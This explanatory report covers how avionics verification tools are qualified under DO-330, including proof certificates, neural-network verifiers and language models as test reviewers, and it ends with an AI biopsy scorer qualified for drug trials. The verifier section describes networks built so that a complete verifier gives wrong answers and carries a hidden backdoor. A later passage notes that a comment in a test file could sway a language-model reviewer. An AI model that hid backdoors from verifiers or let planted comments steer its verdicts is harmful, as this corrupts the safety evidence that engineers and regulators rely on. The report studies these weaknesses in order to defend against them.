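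Correnson lists limited handling of overlaps, where two addresses refer to the same memory, among Caveat's restrictions, and Airbus engineers had to review the code for them by hand. Suppose a function adds 1 to the number stored at one address and then writes 0 to a second address. A tool that assumes the two addresses are different will prove that the first number has risen by 1, but if another part of the program supplies the same address twice, the number will be 0. Someone who treats the tool as a black box may never think to test this case, whereas a full set of tool requirements ought to state the assumption.

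### Claiming less credit, or earning more later

An applicant that qualifies a proof tool at TQL-5 instead of TQL-4 has to keep the unit tests and loses much of the saving. If TQL-4 is unachievable only because the vendor of a commercial tool has not supplied the necessary data, DO-330 allows the applicant to provide the missing data itself.

If the unit tests never find an error that the proofs missed, the company can later cite this service history and propose to drop the tests. Pothon presents this as TQL-5 qualification supplemented by the recorded data. According to Souyris and colleagues, Airbus instead based its argument for Caveat on the completeness of the contracts.

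Such records are relevant because the tests are worth keeping only for errors that they alone would catch. An error that both checks miss gets through with or without the tests. But the strength of the evidence depends on how many errors there were to find. Suppose the two checks ran on the same code, which contained 30 detectable errors, and the proofs found them all. If 10 per cent of errors were of a kind that only tests could catch, the proofs would still find all 30 about 4 per cent of the time. If the share were 5 per cent, they would do so about 21 per cent of the time. If it were 1 per cent, the company would need about 300 errors before a perfect record became similarly unlikely.

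A clean record may also mean that the tests were poor. In Airbus's newer process, a program generates both the contracts for proof and the pass conditions for tests from the same formal requirements. If a requirement is wrong, code that meets it will pass both the proof and the test. The record might then justify dropping those tests, but it would not show that the proofs were thorough, because better tests might have found errors.

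The record also has to include every benefit of the tests. Souyris and colleagues point out that tests on newly developed hardware reveal hardware defects too, which a log of software errors would omit.

Finally, service history is evidence only about a particular tool in a particular environment. Caveat had become obsolete, and Airbus began to replace it with a tool called Frama-C/WP. In a 2011 trial, the new tool proved fewer than half of the conditions automatically, and its developers spent years improving it. Caveat's record, however good, could not show what faults those changes introduced. Unit tests would have offered some protection against them.

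A company could get better evidence by planting flaws, such as wrong limits or misplaced brackets, in copies of real code and running both checks on them. It would know how many errors there were to find, and could repeat the trial whenever the tool changed. The result would still depend on how closely the planted flaws resembled the mistakes programmers make.

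## Checking a verifier's answers with a smaller program

Engineers who test a proof tool by planting flaws in code will probably write a script to compare the tool's reports with their list of flaws, and a bug in the script could hide a bug in the tool. If somebody must then qualify the script, they face the same problem with whatever they use to test it, so any scheme for qualifying tools has to end this regress at some point.

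### Where the chain of checkers ends

Under DO-330, a helper that could insert an error into a tool must meet that tool's level, and a helper that could only miss an error needs TQL-5. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains that this rule, in section 4.4.e, covers only the helpers of tools at TQL-1 to TQL-4. If developers use a coverage analyser to measure how thoroughly they have tested a code generator, the analyser needs TQL-5, but the script they use to test the analyser needs no qualification.

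For tools that write code, DO-330 has a real solution to the regress. If nobody verifies the output of a TQL-1 tool's helper, the helper must also be at TQL-1, and the same rule applies to the helper's own helper. The chain ends at the first tool whose output somebody checks. For tools that only check, DO-330 ends the chain by convention, which gives no reason to believe that the script works.

The convention is sensible up to a point. A bug in the script does harm only if it hides a fault in the analyser, which hides a gap in the tests, which in turn hides a fault in the generator. These four problems are unlikely to coincide if they have separate causes. But as with a vendor's qualification kit, a single misunderstanding of MC/DC could cause errors in the analyser, its tests and the script together.

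Another way to end the regress is to make the last checker so small that people can examine all of it. This works only if the large tool supplies reasons with its answers.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Kind 2 is a model checker from the University of Iowa. It takes a model of a program, which describes the program's possible states and how it moves between them, and a property that should hold in every state the program can reach. It then searches for either a sequence of steps that breaks the property or a proof that no such sequence exists.

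Suppose a flight program stores readings in pairs, and a counter marks where the current pair begins. The counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each step and returns to 0 after 10. An engineer wants to be sure the counter never reaches 7, where the program would read half of one pair and half of the next.

This counter takes only six values, so a tool could try them all. Avionics models can have far too many states for that, so Kind 2 uses induction instead. It tries to show that the property holds at the start, and that whenever it holds at one step it also holds at the next. The second part fails here because a counter at 5 would go to 7. The real counter never reaches 5, but the property alone does not rule that out, so the proof needs the extra fact that the counter is always even.

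Finding such facts is harder than checking them. Kind 2 runs several search methods at once to find them, and a proof may use hundreds. Confirming that the facts are enough takes three checks. In the table, x is the state of the program and x′ is its state one step later.

| What to check | Applied to the counter |
|---|---|
| The facts hold at the start | 0 is even |
| If the facts hold for x, they hold for x′ | Adding 2 to an even number, or returning to 0, gives an even number |
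| The facts imply the property | An even number cannot be 7 |

According to *Proof Certificates*, part of the documentation for the model checker Kind 2, most model checkers supply no evidence when they report that a property holds, although they are complicated programs and can have bugs. When a property fails, the engineer receives a trace of the steps that break it and can usually replay them on the real system.

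A proof certificate fills this gap. It is a record of the verifier's reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check.

### Qualifying Kind 2 or qualifying its checker

Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, and the University of Iowa compared the two approaches in a study for NASA. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) describes case studies of open-source tools and investigates whether a qualified certificate checker could replace a qualified model checker. The study only simulated qualifying the model checker Kind 2, so it provides evidence about what a company would have to produce, but not about what a certification authority would accept.

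The difference between the approaches matters most at TQL-4, where somebody would have to document and verify all of Kind 2's search methods. They might have to repeat part of this work for each new release, which is awkward for a research tool that changes often.

With certificates, the applicant qualifies only the checker and runs it on every answer. A new version of Kind 2 may contain new bugs, but if it wrongly reports that a property holds, a sound checker will reject the certificate. A company that checked every proof this way would not have to build up a new service history each time it changed tools.

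The checker needs the same qualification level as the model checker would have. If the applicant uses the proofs to cancel tests of level A software, that level is presumably TQL-4, as it would be for Caveat. Qualifying the checker takes less work because it is smaller and doesn't have to be requalified each time Kind 2 changes.

Mebsout and Tinelli (2016), in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, also consider proving the model checker itself correct, once and for all. They argue that this would take enormous effort and that any change to the tool would mean redoing the proofs. Certificates need much less human work, but the computer has to produce and check one for every answer. *Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, a set of slides, claims only that certificates can supplement traditional qualification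 and partly address DO-330's objectives.

### How Kind 2 builds a certificate

A Kind 2 certificate has two parts, a list of facts and a number, k. In the example of the counter, k is 1, because if the facts hold at one step, that is enough to prove they hold at the next. Some proofs have to assume that the facts have held for several steps in a row, and k is the number of steps. The first check in the table then has to cover the first k steps of the program, and the second has to cover any k consecutive steps.

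A large k makes checking slow, since the work grows roughly with the square of k. Where possible, Kind 2 therefore lowers k and removes unnecessary facts before it issues the certificate. In Mebsout and Tinelli's tests, this shortened the list of facts for 42 per cent of the problems, by 74 per cent on average. For one problem it removed 236 of 243 facts, and for another it cut k from 36 to 2.

An SMT solver called CVC4 carries out the three checks. SMT solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. They are also large and complicated, so trusting their answers raises the same problem as trusting the verifier's. CVC4 therefore has to output a proof as a chain of small steps, and a final program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

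That final program has 5,300 lines of C++, and the rules add another 444. A team could review all of this line by line, which would not be realistic for the model checker and the solver together. But neither the review nor the checker would be much use if the rules were wrong. In 2016 the rules were incomplete, and CVC4 filled the gaps in its proofs with a temporary rule that allowed it to conclude anything. Mebsout and Tinelli disclose this and say that the developers will phase the rule out. Until then, an applicant would have to reject every certificate that used it.

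Errors can also enter earlier, when Kind 2 translates the engineers' models from a language called Lustre into logical formulas. If the translation is wrong, Kind 2 may produce a valid proof about a model that differs from the one the engineers wrote.

Mebsout and Tinelli compared the translation with one made by JKind, another model checker for Lustre, instead of trying to prove it correct. Kind 2 builds a combined model that feeds the same inputs to both translations. It then tries to prove that the property always has the same truth value in both, and this proof gets its own certificate.

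One example is a component that outputs 1 at the first step and, at each later step, the larger of its previous output and the sum of its two inputs. The property to be checked is that the output is positive whenever both inputs are. The two tools represent the first step differently, but they agree at every step on whether the property holds, which is all the comparison requires.

Mebsout and Tinelli tested the method on models whose properties Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. They could produce and check a proof of the property for about 80 per cent of these models, and proofs of both the property and the translation for about 60 per cent. The whole process took at most about ten times as long as finding the original proof. Most failures occurred because CVC4 could not yet write out all its reasoning, so a solver that could write out more of it would probably do better.

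When a certificate is missing, engineers can see that they have no proof they can rely on, so they aren't misled. Missing certificates do reduce the savings, though, because a project with the same results as the 2016 prototype would have needed other evidence, such as tests, for four in ten properties.

### Conditions for checking an unqualified tool

DO-330 has a list of frequently asked questions that discusses using a qualified tool to verify an unqualified tool's output. Pothon stresses that the list is supporting information and not new guidance. The discussion covers four considerations, and problems could arise with each even if the checker has no bugs.

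| Consideration | How it could go wrong with Kind 2 and a qualified checker |
|---|---|
| The checking must cover every objective that applies to the output | The applicant also claims that the model conforms to its modelling standards, which the proof does not address |
| Engineers must set up the qualified tool correctly | They load a file of rules that still contains the rule allowing any conclusion |
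| One error must not affect both tools | Both translators misread the same feature of Lustre |
| The unqualified tool must not interfere with the qualified one | Kind 2 overwrites one of the checker's files |

The committee was mainly concerned about the first of these. A narrow check is easy to mistake for a broad one, especially when the checker is rigorous. For example, a qualified tool might confirm that generated source code follows the coding standard without checking whether the code does what the engineers' diagrams require.

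Common-cause errors are harder to rule out. As protection, Pothon mentions separate teams, dissimilar techniques and separate development processes, and warns about shared components such as software libraries. JKind does well on most of these points. Its developers at Rockwell Collins wrote it in Java, while Kind 2 is in OCaml, and the two tools share no code. But Kind, the forerunner of Kind 2, inspired JKind's design, so JKind's developers could have picked up a misreading of Lustre from it. Mebsout and Tinelli say a user has to trust, among other things, that the tools don't have identical defects.

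The proof checker is also on that list. One remedy is to prove the checker correct, which is realistic for a program of a few thousand lines. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes checkers of this kind, two of which check the answers in an international competition for SAT solvers, programs that solve large logical puzzles. The proof of a checker depends in turn on the software that checked that proof, so some software must still be trusted, but only a small core that many projects use and many people have examined.

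### When two unqualified tools agree

An applicant might try to avoid qualification by running two different verifiers and accepting a result only when they agree. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*, another set of slides, suggests that neither tool would need qualification on a literal reading of DO-330 or of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. Each tool verifies the other's output, and the rules require qualification only when a tool's output has not been verified.

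Experts have not settled whether this is acceptable. DO-330 gives dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative to normal qualification. In a separate paper on the subject, Pothon says that the Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the approach, found it controversial and withdrew a proposed information paper.

The literal reading gives too much weight to agreement. Suppose each tool wrongly accepts 1 flaw in 20. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same flaw only 1 time in 400. If half of each tool's mistakes come from a shared misunderstanding, both will accept about 1 flaw in 39, roughly ten times as many. The applicant cannot easily tell which case applies, and the risk of shared misunderstandings is likely to be greater when both tools are language models trained on similar text.

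A certificate avoids most of this uncertainty. The checker examines the reasons for Kind 2's answer, so its result does not depend on how often Kind 2 is right. Only confidence in the translation still depends on agreement between two tools.

### Errors in neural-network verifiers

The same problem is worse for neural network verifiers. A network's behaviour depends on numbers set in training, so engineers cannot trace each requirement to particular lines of code. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that a small change in a network's input can cause a large change in its output. A verifier can prove that this will not happen anywhere within a stated range of inputs. If the verifier is wrong, reviewers may have no readable program in which to notice the mistake.

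Rounding is one source of mistakes. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million after that addition gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network and its verifier that do the same sum in different orders can therefore get different results, one showing a signal and the other showing none.

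Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could exploit this. They built networks for which a leading verifier gave badly wrong answers, even though it was "complete", meaning that its answers were exact in theory. They used the same trick to add a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular input, that the verifier missed entirely. Jia and Rinard found that ordinary networks were vulnerable too, when they took trained image classifiers that a complete verifier had declared robust and found inputs that broke the guarantee.

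Programming errors can also make a verifier give wrong answers. When a verifier reports that a difficult property holds, testers often have no independent way to check. An annual competition for these verifiers penalises a tool if another entrant finds a counterexample to its claim, but a false claim goes unpenalised if nobody finds one. SoundnessBench, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2024, tests verifiers on networks with deliberately planted counterexamples, which the training process hides from the usual search methods. Any verifier that reports such a network as safe must be wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in well-established tools.

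These results don't show how often verifiers are wrong in ordinary use, because an attacker designed some of the networks and others were designed to be difficult for a benchmark. But a company that relied on a verifier to replace testing would have to consider that its network could be of either kind, particularly if it got the network from somebody else.

### Proofs about neural networks

Certificates can protect against the verifier's mistakes here too. Marabou is a neural-network verifier that researchers have applied to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In 2022, Isac and colleagues extended it to produce proofs. A very small network can illustrate how these proofs work.

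The network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron outputs the value it receives if that value is positive, and 0 otherwise. The first neuron receives x − y and the second receives y − x. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, and the property to prove is that this sum never exceeds 1.

The verifier starts from the assumption that the output exceeds 1 and searches for a contradiction in each case. If x is at least as large as y, the second neuron outputs 0, so the network's output is x − y. But x is at most 1 and y is at least 0, so x − y cannot exceed 1. If y is larger, the same argument works with x and y swapped.

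The certificate records how the verifier divided the problem into cases. For each case, it lists which inequalities to combine, and what to multiply each by, to reach a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever a set of linear inequalities cannot all be true. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and does the arithmetic, without having to search for anything.

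With two neurons there are only two cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, and every combination of active and inactive neurons could in principle be a separate case. A good verifier rules out huge groups of combinations at once, but the certificate still has to justify each step, so difficult problems can lead to very long proofs. Isac and colleagues produced proofs in almost all cases on the ACAS Xu networks and reported only a small increase in running time.

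The original checker was a C++ program that used limited-precision arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors of its own. Desmartin and colleagues later wrote another checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that it accepts only valid certificates.

Exact arithmetic keeps rounding errors out of the proof, but the proof describes a network that calculates exactly, while the one on the aircraft rounds its results. Airbus faced a similar gap between source code and the compiled program, and kept some tests to cover it. An applicant that used Marabou's proofs would need comparable evidence, such as a limit on how far rounding could change the network's output.

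Network size is another restriction. In 2023 Durand and colleagues judged formal verifiers too slow for realistic aerospace networks and limited to small, simple designs. Two of the three worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, and they were proposing a different method. Their judgement was a little harsh, because the verifiers' annual competition has included image networks with millions of parameters. The faster tools get much of their speed from approximations and graphics processors, and a certificate would have to account for every approximation.

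A valid certificate can also be about the wrong property. According to Durand and colleagues, most methods cover small changes to individual pixels. This is a reasonable model of sensor noise, but it does not include the changes in brightness or scale that a camera on an approaching aircraft will encounter.

### Answers without a checkable reason

Durand and colleagues prefer a statistical verifier for a network that helps an aircraft find the runway. The verifier samples simulated landing conditions, fits a simpler model to the results and uses it to estimate how often the network will fail. In their illustrative safety analysis, the system is allowed to miss the runway in at most 1 approach in 10,000. A small program could repeat the calculation, but it could not confirm that the simulated conditions resemble real approaches, so somebody has to examine the simulator and the data.

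An AI tool that reviews documents or looks for dangerous behaviour in another AI system produces even less that a checker can use. The tool may explain why it found nothing wrong, but no agreed rules would let a program confirm that each step follows or that the tool considered every case. The explanation may help a human reviewer, who would still have to repeat much of the work.

It is easier to check a report that something is wrong. If the tool supplies an input that is supposed to make a program fail, an engineer can run the program on that input, just as a user of Kind 2 can replay a trace. This protects against false alarms. But a checking tool needs qualification because it might miss a flaw, and in that case the engineer has no failing input to run.

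An unreliable tool may still be useful if an auditor can state the question formally. A language model could propose the extra facts for a proof about the counter, and a small checker would accept "the counter is always even" and reject a bad suggestion. The model would not need to be qualified for this job, because the checker would verify everything it contributed. But somebody would first have to express the property in logic, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a claim such as "this system will not deceive its users".

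## Language-model tools in avionics projects

Much of the checking in an avionics project cannot be done by proof. Engineers read requirements and test procedures written in ordinary English and judge whether they are good enough. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can attempt the same job. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), a set of slides by an engineer at the software company Wind River, mentions the related uses of generating tests from natural-language descriptions and writing requirements for existing code.

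The qualification level depends on how the tool is used. If a model wrote level A flight code and nobody checked it, the applicant would need evidence at TQL-1 of how the developer specified, designed and coded the model. Most of that evidence does not exist, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training. A model that only reviews people's work could qualify at TQL-5, where the applicant treats the tool as a black box. This is the most favourable case for language models under DO-330, though no company appears to have announced such a qualification.

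### A gap in the tests

Suppose a requirement reads, "If fuel pressure stays below 20 psi for 3 seconds, the software shall start the standby pump." One test holds the pressure at 15 psi for 5 seconds and checks that the pump is running at the end. Another holds it at 25 psi and checks that the pump stays off. The programmer has forgotten the delay, so the pump starts as soon as the pressure drops below 20 psi.

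Both tests pass. A coverage analyser finds nothing wrong either, because the tests exercise all the existing code and the code for the delay is missing. But a reviewer who compares the tests with the requirement should notice that no test lowers the pressure for less than 3 seconds.

DO-178C requires an analysis of whether the tests cover the requirements. If a company uses a language model for this analysis and keeps all its other checks, the model could miss an error but not insert one. Criterion 3 therefore applies, and the model must be qualified at TQL-5.

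### Requirements that a tester can use

The company first has to write Tool Operational Requirements. The unsigned Hardware AI Review article *Why Hardware Certification Programs Are Starting to Demand AI Tool Qualification* argues that for most language-model tools these either don't exist or cannot be accurate without misrepresenting how the model works. Its example is a tool that "identifies likely traceability links based on semantic similarity". That wording describes a capability but gives a tester no way to decide whether the tool has passed.

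The example is fair, but the argument goes too far for TQL-5, where the requirements describe what the user needs and not how the tool works. The company could require the tool to report a gap for each time delay in a requirement unless some test ends the condition before the delay has passed. Two engineers could apply that rule to the pump and agree on the right answer.

Such rules do not cover everything. If a requirement says that a display must remain readable when a sensor fails, experienced reviewers may disagree about which tests are enough. The company could limit its claim to requirements written in a fixed template and leave the rest to people. But a stricter template would let a conventional program do more of the job, and a language model is most useful on requirements whose correct answers are hardest to define.

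The word "shall" causes a further problem. A coverage analyser that breaks one of its requirements has a bug that somebody can find and describe, but a language model will sometimes overlook a missing test without having any such bug. The company could write "at least 98 per cent of gaps" instead, which would be more honest, but DO-330 does not specify an acceptable percentage.

### Repeatable answers from a fixed version

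Charrier objects that AI results are probabilistic and so do not fit qualification, which is deterministic. Hardware AI Review similarly says that a tool given the same requirement twice can produce different results, whereas qualification tests depend on repeatability.

This is true of how most people use language models, but it is not inherent in them. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and other software then picks one at random. An engineer can replace the random choice with a rule that always takes the most probable option. Rounding may still cause small differences, because the order in which a shared computer adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is handling.

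In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with the random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. Its researchers then rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the server's load. After that change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

However, repeatability proves less about a language model than about a coverage analyser. A frozen model may give the right answer about the pump every time, but a wrong one if somebody changes "stays below" to "remains under". English has no published grammar from which the company could work out which inputs the tool will treat alike.

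Running the model only once also misses useful information. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, suggests comparing several outputs as a consistency check. The company could run the model five times, with a different fixed random seed each time, and report a gap if any run found one. The whole procedure would still be repeatable.

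Keeping the version fixed depends mostly on who controls the model. Hardware AI Review points out that DO-330 requires configuration control, which is difficult if a vendor updates the model behind an online service. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can archive the file as it would a compiler. It also has to archive the prompt, the settings and any reference documents it supplies, because changing any of these can alter the answers.

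### Known problems and unusual inputs

An analysis of a tool's known problems is useful when each problem is limited to identifiable cases, such as one kind of statement that a coverage analyser ignores. Engineers who know only that a language model sometimes overlooks a missing test cannot tell which of its reports to doubt.

The company can look for patterns in the misses from its own trials. If most misses involve time delays, it can exclude requirements with delays from the claim and have people review those requirements. This does not help with misses that follow no pattern.

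Unusual inputs are a greater risk with language models than with conventional tools. If half a file is missing, a conventional program will often stop with an error, whereas a language model may return a fluent report on the half it received. The model's verdict might also be influenced by a comment in a test file that someone has already accepted the coverage, which testers of a conventional coverage analyser would not think to check for.

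Ordinary software around the model can deal with part of this by checking that every requirement number in the input also appears in the output, rejecting files that are too long, and removing comments. The company can qualify that software in the usual way. The remaining danger is that the model misinterprets an input that is complete and correctly formatted.

Charrier also asks how the developer trained the AI and whether anyone can explain its decisions. The TQL-5 objectives do not require an answer to either question. But an authority might reasonably argue that the black-box approach suits tools that apply fixed rules, and might examine the method separately, as the authorities did with unit proof at Airbus.

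### The statistical case for qualification

Human reviewers are not deterministic either, and nobody asks for a list of their known problems. If the aim is a tool at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces, a company could measure directly whether a language model meets that standard.

It could take 300 requirements with adequate tests and remove one necessary test from each, creating 300 planted flaws. It would then mix these with requirements whose tests are complete and give the whole set to the tool and, separately, to experienced reviewers. The requirements with complete tests would show how often the tool and the reviewers raised false alarms.

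If the tool found all 300 gaps, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the tool's miss rate was below 1 per cent, because a tool that missed 1 gap in 100 would get a perfect score only about 5 per cent of the time. If the tool missed 3, the limit would rise to about 2.6 per cent. To show a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, the tool would need a perfect score on about 3,000 gaps. These statistical methods are decades old, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, cites a 1934 paper on such limits and a 1983 article on how to interpret a record with no failures.

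If the reviewers missed 30 of the same 300 gaps and the tool missed only 3, a company that rejected the tool for being probabilistic would keep the worse check. Medicines regulators already accept some AI tools on statistical evidence, and NASA expects plans for evaluating AI systems to include probabilistic acceptance thresholds. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest concept paper on AI, reports that the agency aims to keep the uncertainty about a learning system within bounds and does not expect anyone to verify its every behaviour.

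The calculation assumes that the planted gaps are representative of real ones and that the tool's misses are independent. Either assumption could easily be false. If the company deleted the same kind of test 300 times, it would learn about only one kind of gap. A tool that misreads every requirement containing "unless" could do well in the trial and badly on a subsystem full of them.

The tool may also make the same mistakes as the other checks. If a language model wrote the tests, the model that reviews them may misread the requirement in the same way. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of benchmark questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. TQL-5 requirements are light because other checks remain, but those checks offer less protection if similar models carry out several of them.

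Someone also has to decide what miss rate is acceptable. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level, so the company cannot derive an acceptable miss rate from the software level. Comparing the tool with human reviewers avoids the need for an absolute figure, but it would favour a poor tool if the reviewers were worse.

### Rules for AI on board and rules for AI tools

Most of the new aviation rules on AI concern systems that operate in an aircraft or in air traffic control. Rule-makers have to consider what happens if such a system fails in use and what a pilot or controller can do about it. For a tool on the ground, the important questions are whether anyone verifies its output and which other checks the company has dropped.

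EASA (2026) gives the clearest official statement on tools in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It writes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This closely follows DO-178C's existing rule and applies it to AI tools across aviation, but the paper does not explain how to qualify one.

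EASA says its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual parts of aviation. A post on the drone blog 120magl, *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, lists "AI verification tools without independent human checks" among the proposal's exclusions. If that is accurate, the unsupervised test reviewer could not earn credit under the proposal, but it would not necessarily be prohibited, because DO-330 would remain in place.

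In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, which is guidance and not law. The announcement describes new material on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, but does not mention tools. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by EASA representative Waller, lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of work alongside the concept paper and the rulemaking. But Issue 03 may have some bearing on such tools, because Charrier's *AI-based Tooling* refers to the draft when discussing their near future. Charrier's slides come from a June 2026 workshop in London run by ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

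The FAA has said less about applicants' tools. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out how it intends to assure the safety of AI, an approach that The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes as incremental. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applies only to the agency's employees and contractors, and had a cancellation date of March 2026. *BWB and AI* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, says that the FAA has no rule or circular on AI-based aircraft design and would hold the results to its existing requirements. An applicant using a language model as a reviewer would presumably also have to follow the existing software circular and DO-330.

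Two standards are also in preparation. As of June, EUROCAE and SAE, an engineering society, planned to publish ED-324/ARP6983 at the end of 2026. It covers aeronautical products that contain AI, so it is mainly about AI in operation. The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI and functional safety across industries, is more relevant to tools. ELISA reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. BSI, the British standards body, lists AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety functions in the scope of the draft's volume of examples. An aviation authority would still have to accept the draft's method before an applicant could earn credit with it.

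### What a human reviewer adds

Charrier advises, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop". This is sensible for anything a model drafts. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), a paper on systems engineering, argues that safety-critical industries already accept tools with uncertified inner workings if qualified people verify the outputs. An engineer can read a draft requirement for the pump and judge whether it is right, regardless of who or what wrote it.

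As with any checker, though, an engineer can confirm a report of no gaps only by repeating the analysis. A project could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop whether its engineer does this or only follows up the gaps that the tool reported. If the tool misses 10 of 100 gaps, an engineer who only follows up the reported gaps will leave all 10, while one who repeats the analysis independently and finds four-fifths of the missed gaps will leave 2.

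A tool can also come to need qualification without anyone deciding to change its role. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an assistant for automotive software with separate functions for generating, editing and verifying code. Developers in that industry must review every change, and they can run the verification function on any code at any time. If a busy developer begins to accept a clean result in place of that review, the assistant would need qualification under aviation's rules.

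In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn against both relying too much on language models and rejecting them without good reason. They classify uses by the model's autonomy, its impact and the observability of what it produces. If observability means how easily an engineer can see a mistake in the output, it is high when a test-review tool reports a gap and low when the tool reports none.

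EASA's conference paper also cautions that having a human in the loop is not enough. NASA recommends measuring how well oversight works, such as by tracking how often reviewers override the AI and how long they spend on the task. A low override rate is ambiguous, because the tool may be accurate or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. A company could find out which by inserting false reports of full coverage and counting how many the reviewers reject.

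The company can also make the reports easier to check by having the tool list each condition in the requirement with the test step that covers it, instead of just reporting "no gaps". For the pump, the list should include high pressure, a long dip and a short dip, so the engineer has only a few steps to look up. If the tool leaves out the short dip, the gap will remain even if every entry on the list is correct, so the engineer also has to compare the list with the requirement. That takes little time when the requirement is a single sentence, but if the requirement depends on several other documents, the engineer may have to repeat most of the analysis.

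## An AI biopsy reader qualified for drug trials

DO-330 does not specify how accurate a language model must be before an avionics company can rely on its reviews. Medicines regulators have had to settle a similar question for AIM-NASH, an AI tool that scores liver biopsies in drug trials. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified the tool in early 2025, in what it called its first qualification opinion on an AI-based method. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did the same in December. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets out the evidence in detail, including results unfavorable to the tool.

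Like an audit tool, AIM-NASH produces evidence about another product. Its output does not become part of the drug, but wrong scores could help an ineffective drug reach the market or keep an effective one off it.

### Disagreement over the same slide

The trials test drugs for MASH, a disease formerly called NASH, in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists judge its severity from a small sample of tissue on glass slides. They score fat and inflammation from 0 to 3 each, ballooning (the swelling of damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4. The first three scores add up to an activity score of at most 8.

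Trials usually admit only patients with an activity score of at least 4, including at least 1 point for each of its three parts. If a pathologist gives a sample 2 for fat, 1 for inflammation and 1 for ballooning, the patient just qualifies. If a second pathologist judges that none of the cells are ballooned, the total drops to 3 and the patient would not qualify. At the end of the trial, a one-point difference can also decide whether the drug appears to have worked for that patient.

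Such differences are common. EMA cites a 2020 study of 678 biopsies in which pathologists agreed on the fibrosis stage only 51 per cent of the time and on the ballooning score 63 per cent of the time. PathAI, the American company that developed AIM-NASH, had three experts look for ballooning in small areas of tissue. In the areas where at least one expert found it, all three did 55 per cent of the time.

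Many trials therefore have two pathologists score each slide and a third settle any disagreement. AIM-NASH is meant to replace this panel with one pathologist who reviews the tool's scores.

### How much the pathologist can change

AIM-NASH uses one group of neural networks to label each pixel of a scanned slide as fat, inflammation, scar tissue and so on, and a second group to turn the resulting map into scores. PathAI trained the first group on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists and the second on scores from ten pathologists. The second group also learned how far each of the ten tended to score high or low, so that PathAI could leave out those biases when scoring new slides.

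EMA qualified AIM-NASH for a specific context of use, meaning the stated purpose and conditions for which a medicines regulator accepts a tool's results. A single central pathologist may use it in mid-stage and late-stage MASH trials, both to select patients and to measure outcomes. The laboratory must scan the slides with an Aperio AT2 scanner. EMA excluded judging whether patients have progressed to cirrhosis, because PathAI had not designed its studies to confirm that the tool could do this.

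The pathologist first checks that the sample is good enough to score and looks for signs of other diseases. The pathologist then accepts or rejects each of the four scores, but is supposed to accept any score within one point of their own. If the difference is two points or more, a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final.

This leaves limited room for human judgement. In the example above, if the tool gave 0 for ballooning and the pathologist would have given 1, the tool's score would stand and the patient would be excluded. If the tool gives 1 for ballooning, the pathologist can never reject the score as wrong, because neither 0 nor 2 is two points away. In PathAI's main study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the feature, but by two points in less than 2 per cent.

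EMA accepts the rule because it reduces individual bias, and says the tool supplements the pathologist's review rather than replacing it. FDA (2025) similarly holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation. But in aviation's terms this use is closest to criterion 2, because the company running the trial relies on the tool to justify dropping the other members of the panel.

### Accuracy with and without the tool

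PathAI's main test used 1,501 biopsies from trials of three drugs, none of which had supplied training data. Expert panels of the usual kind provided the reference scores. Eight pathologists scored slides unaided, at least three per case, and six used AIM-NASH under the two-point rule.

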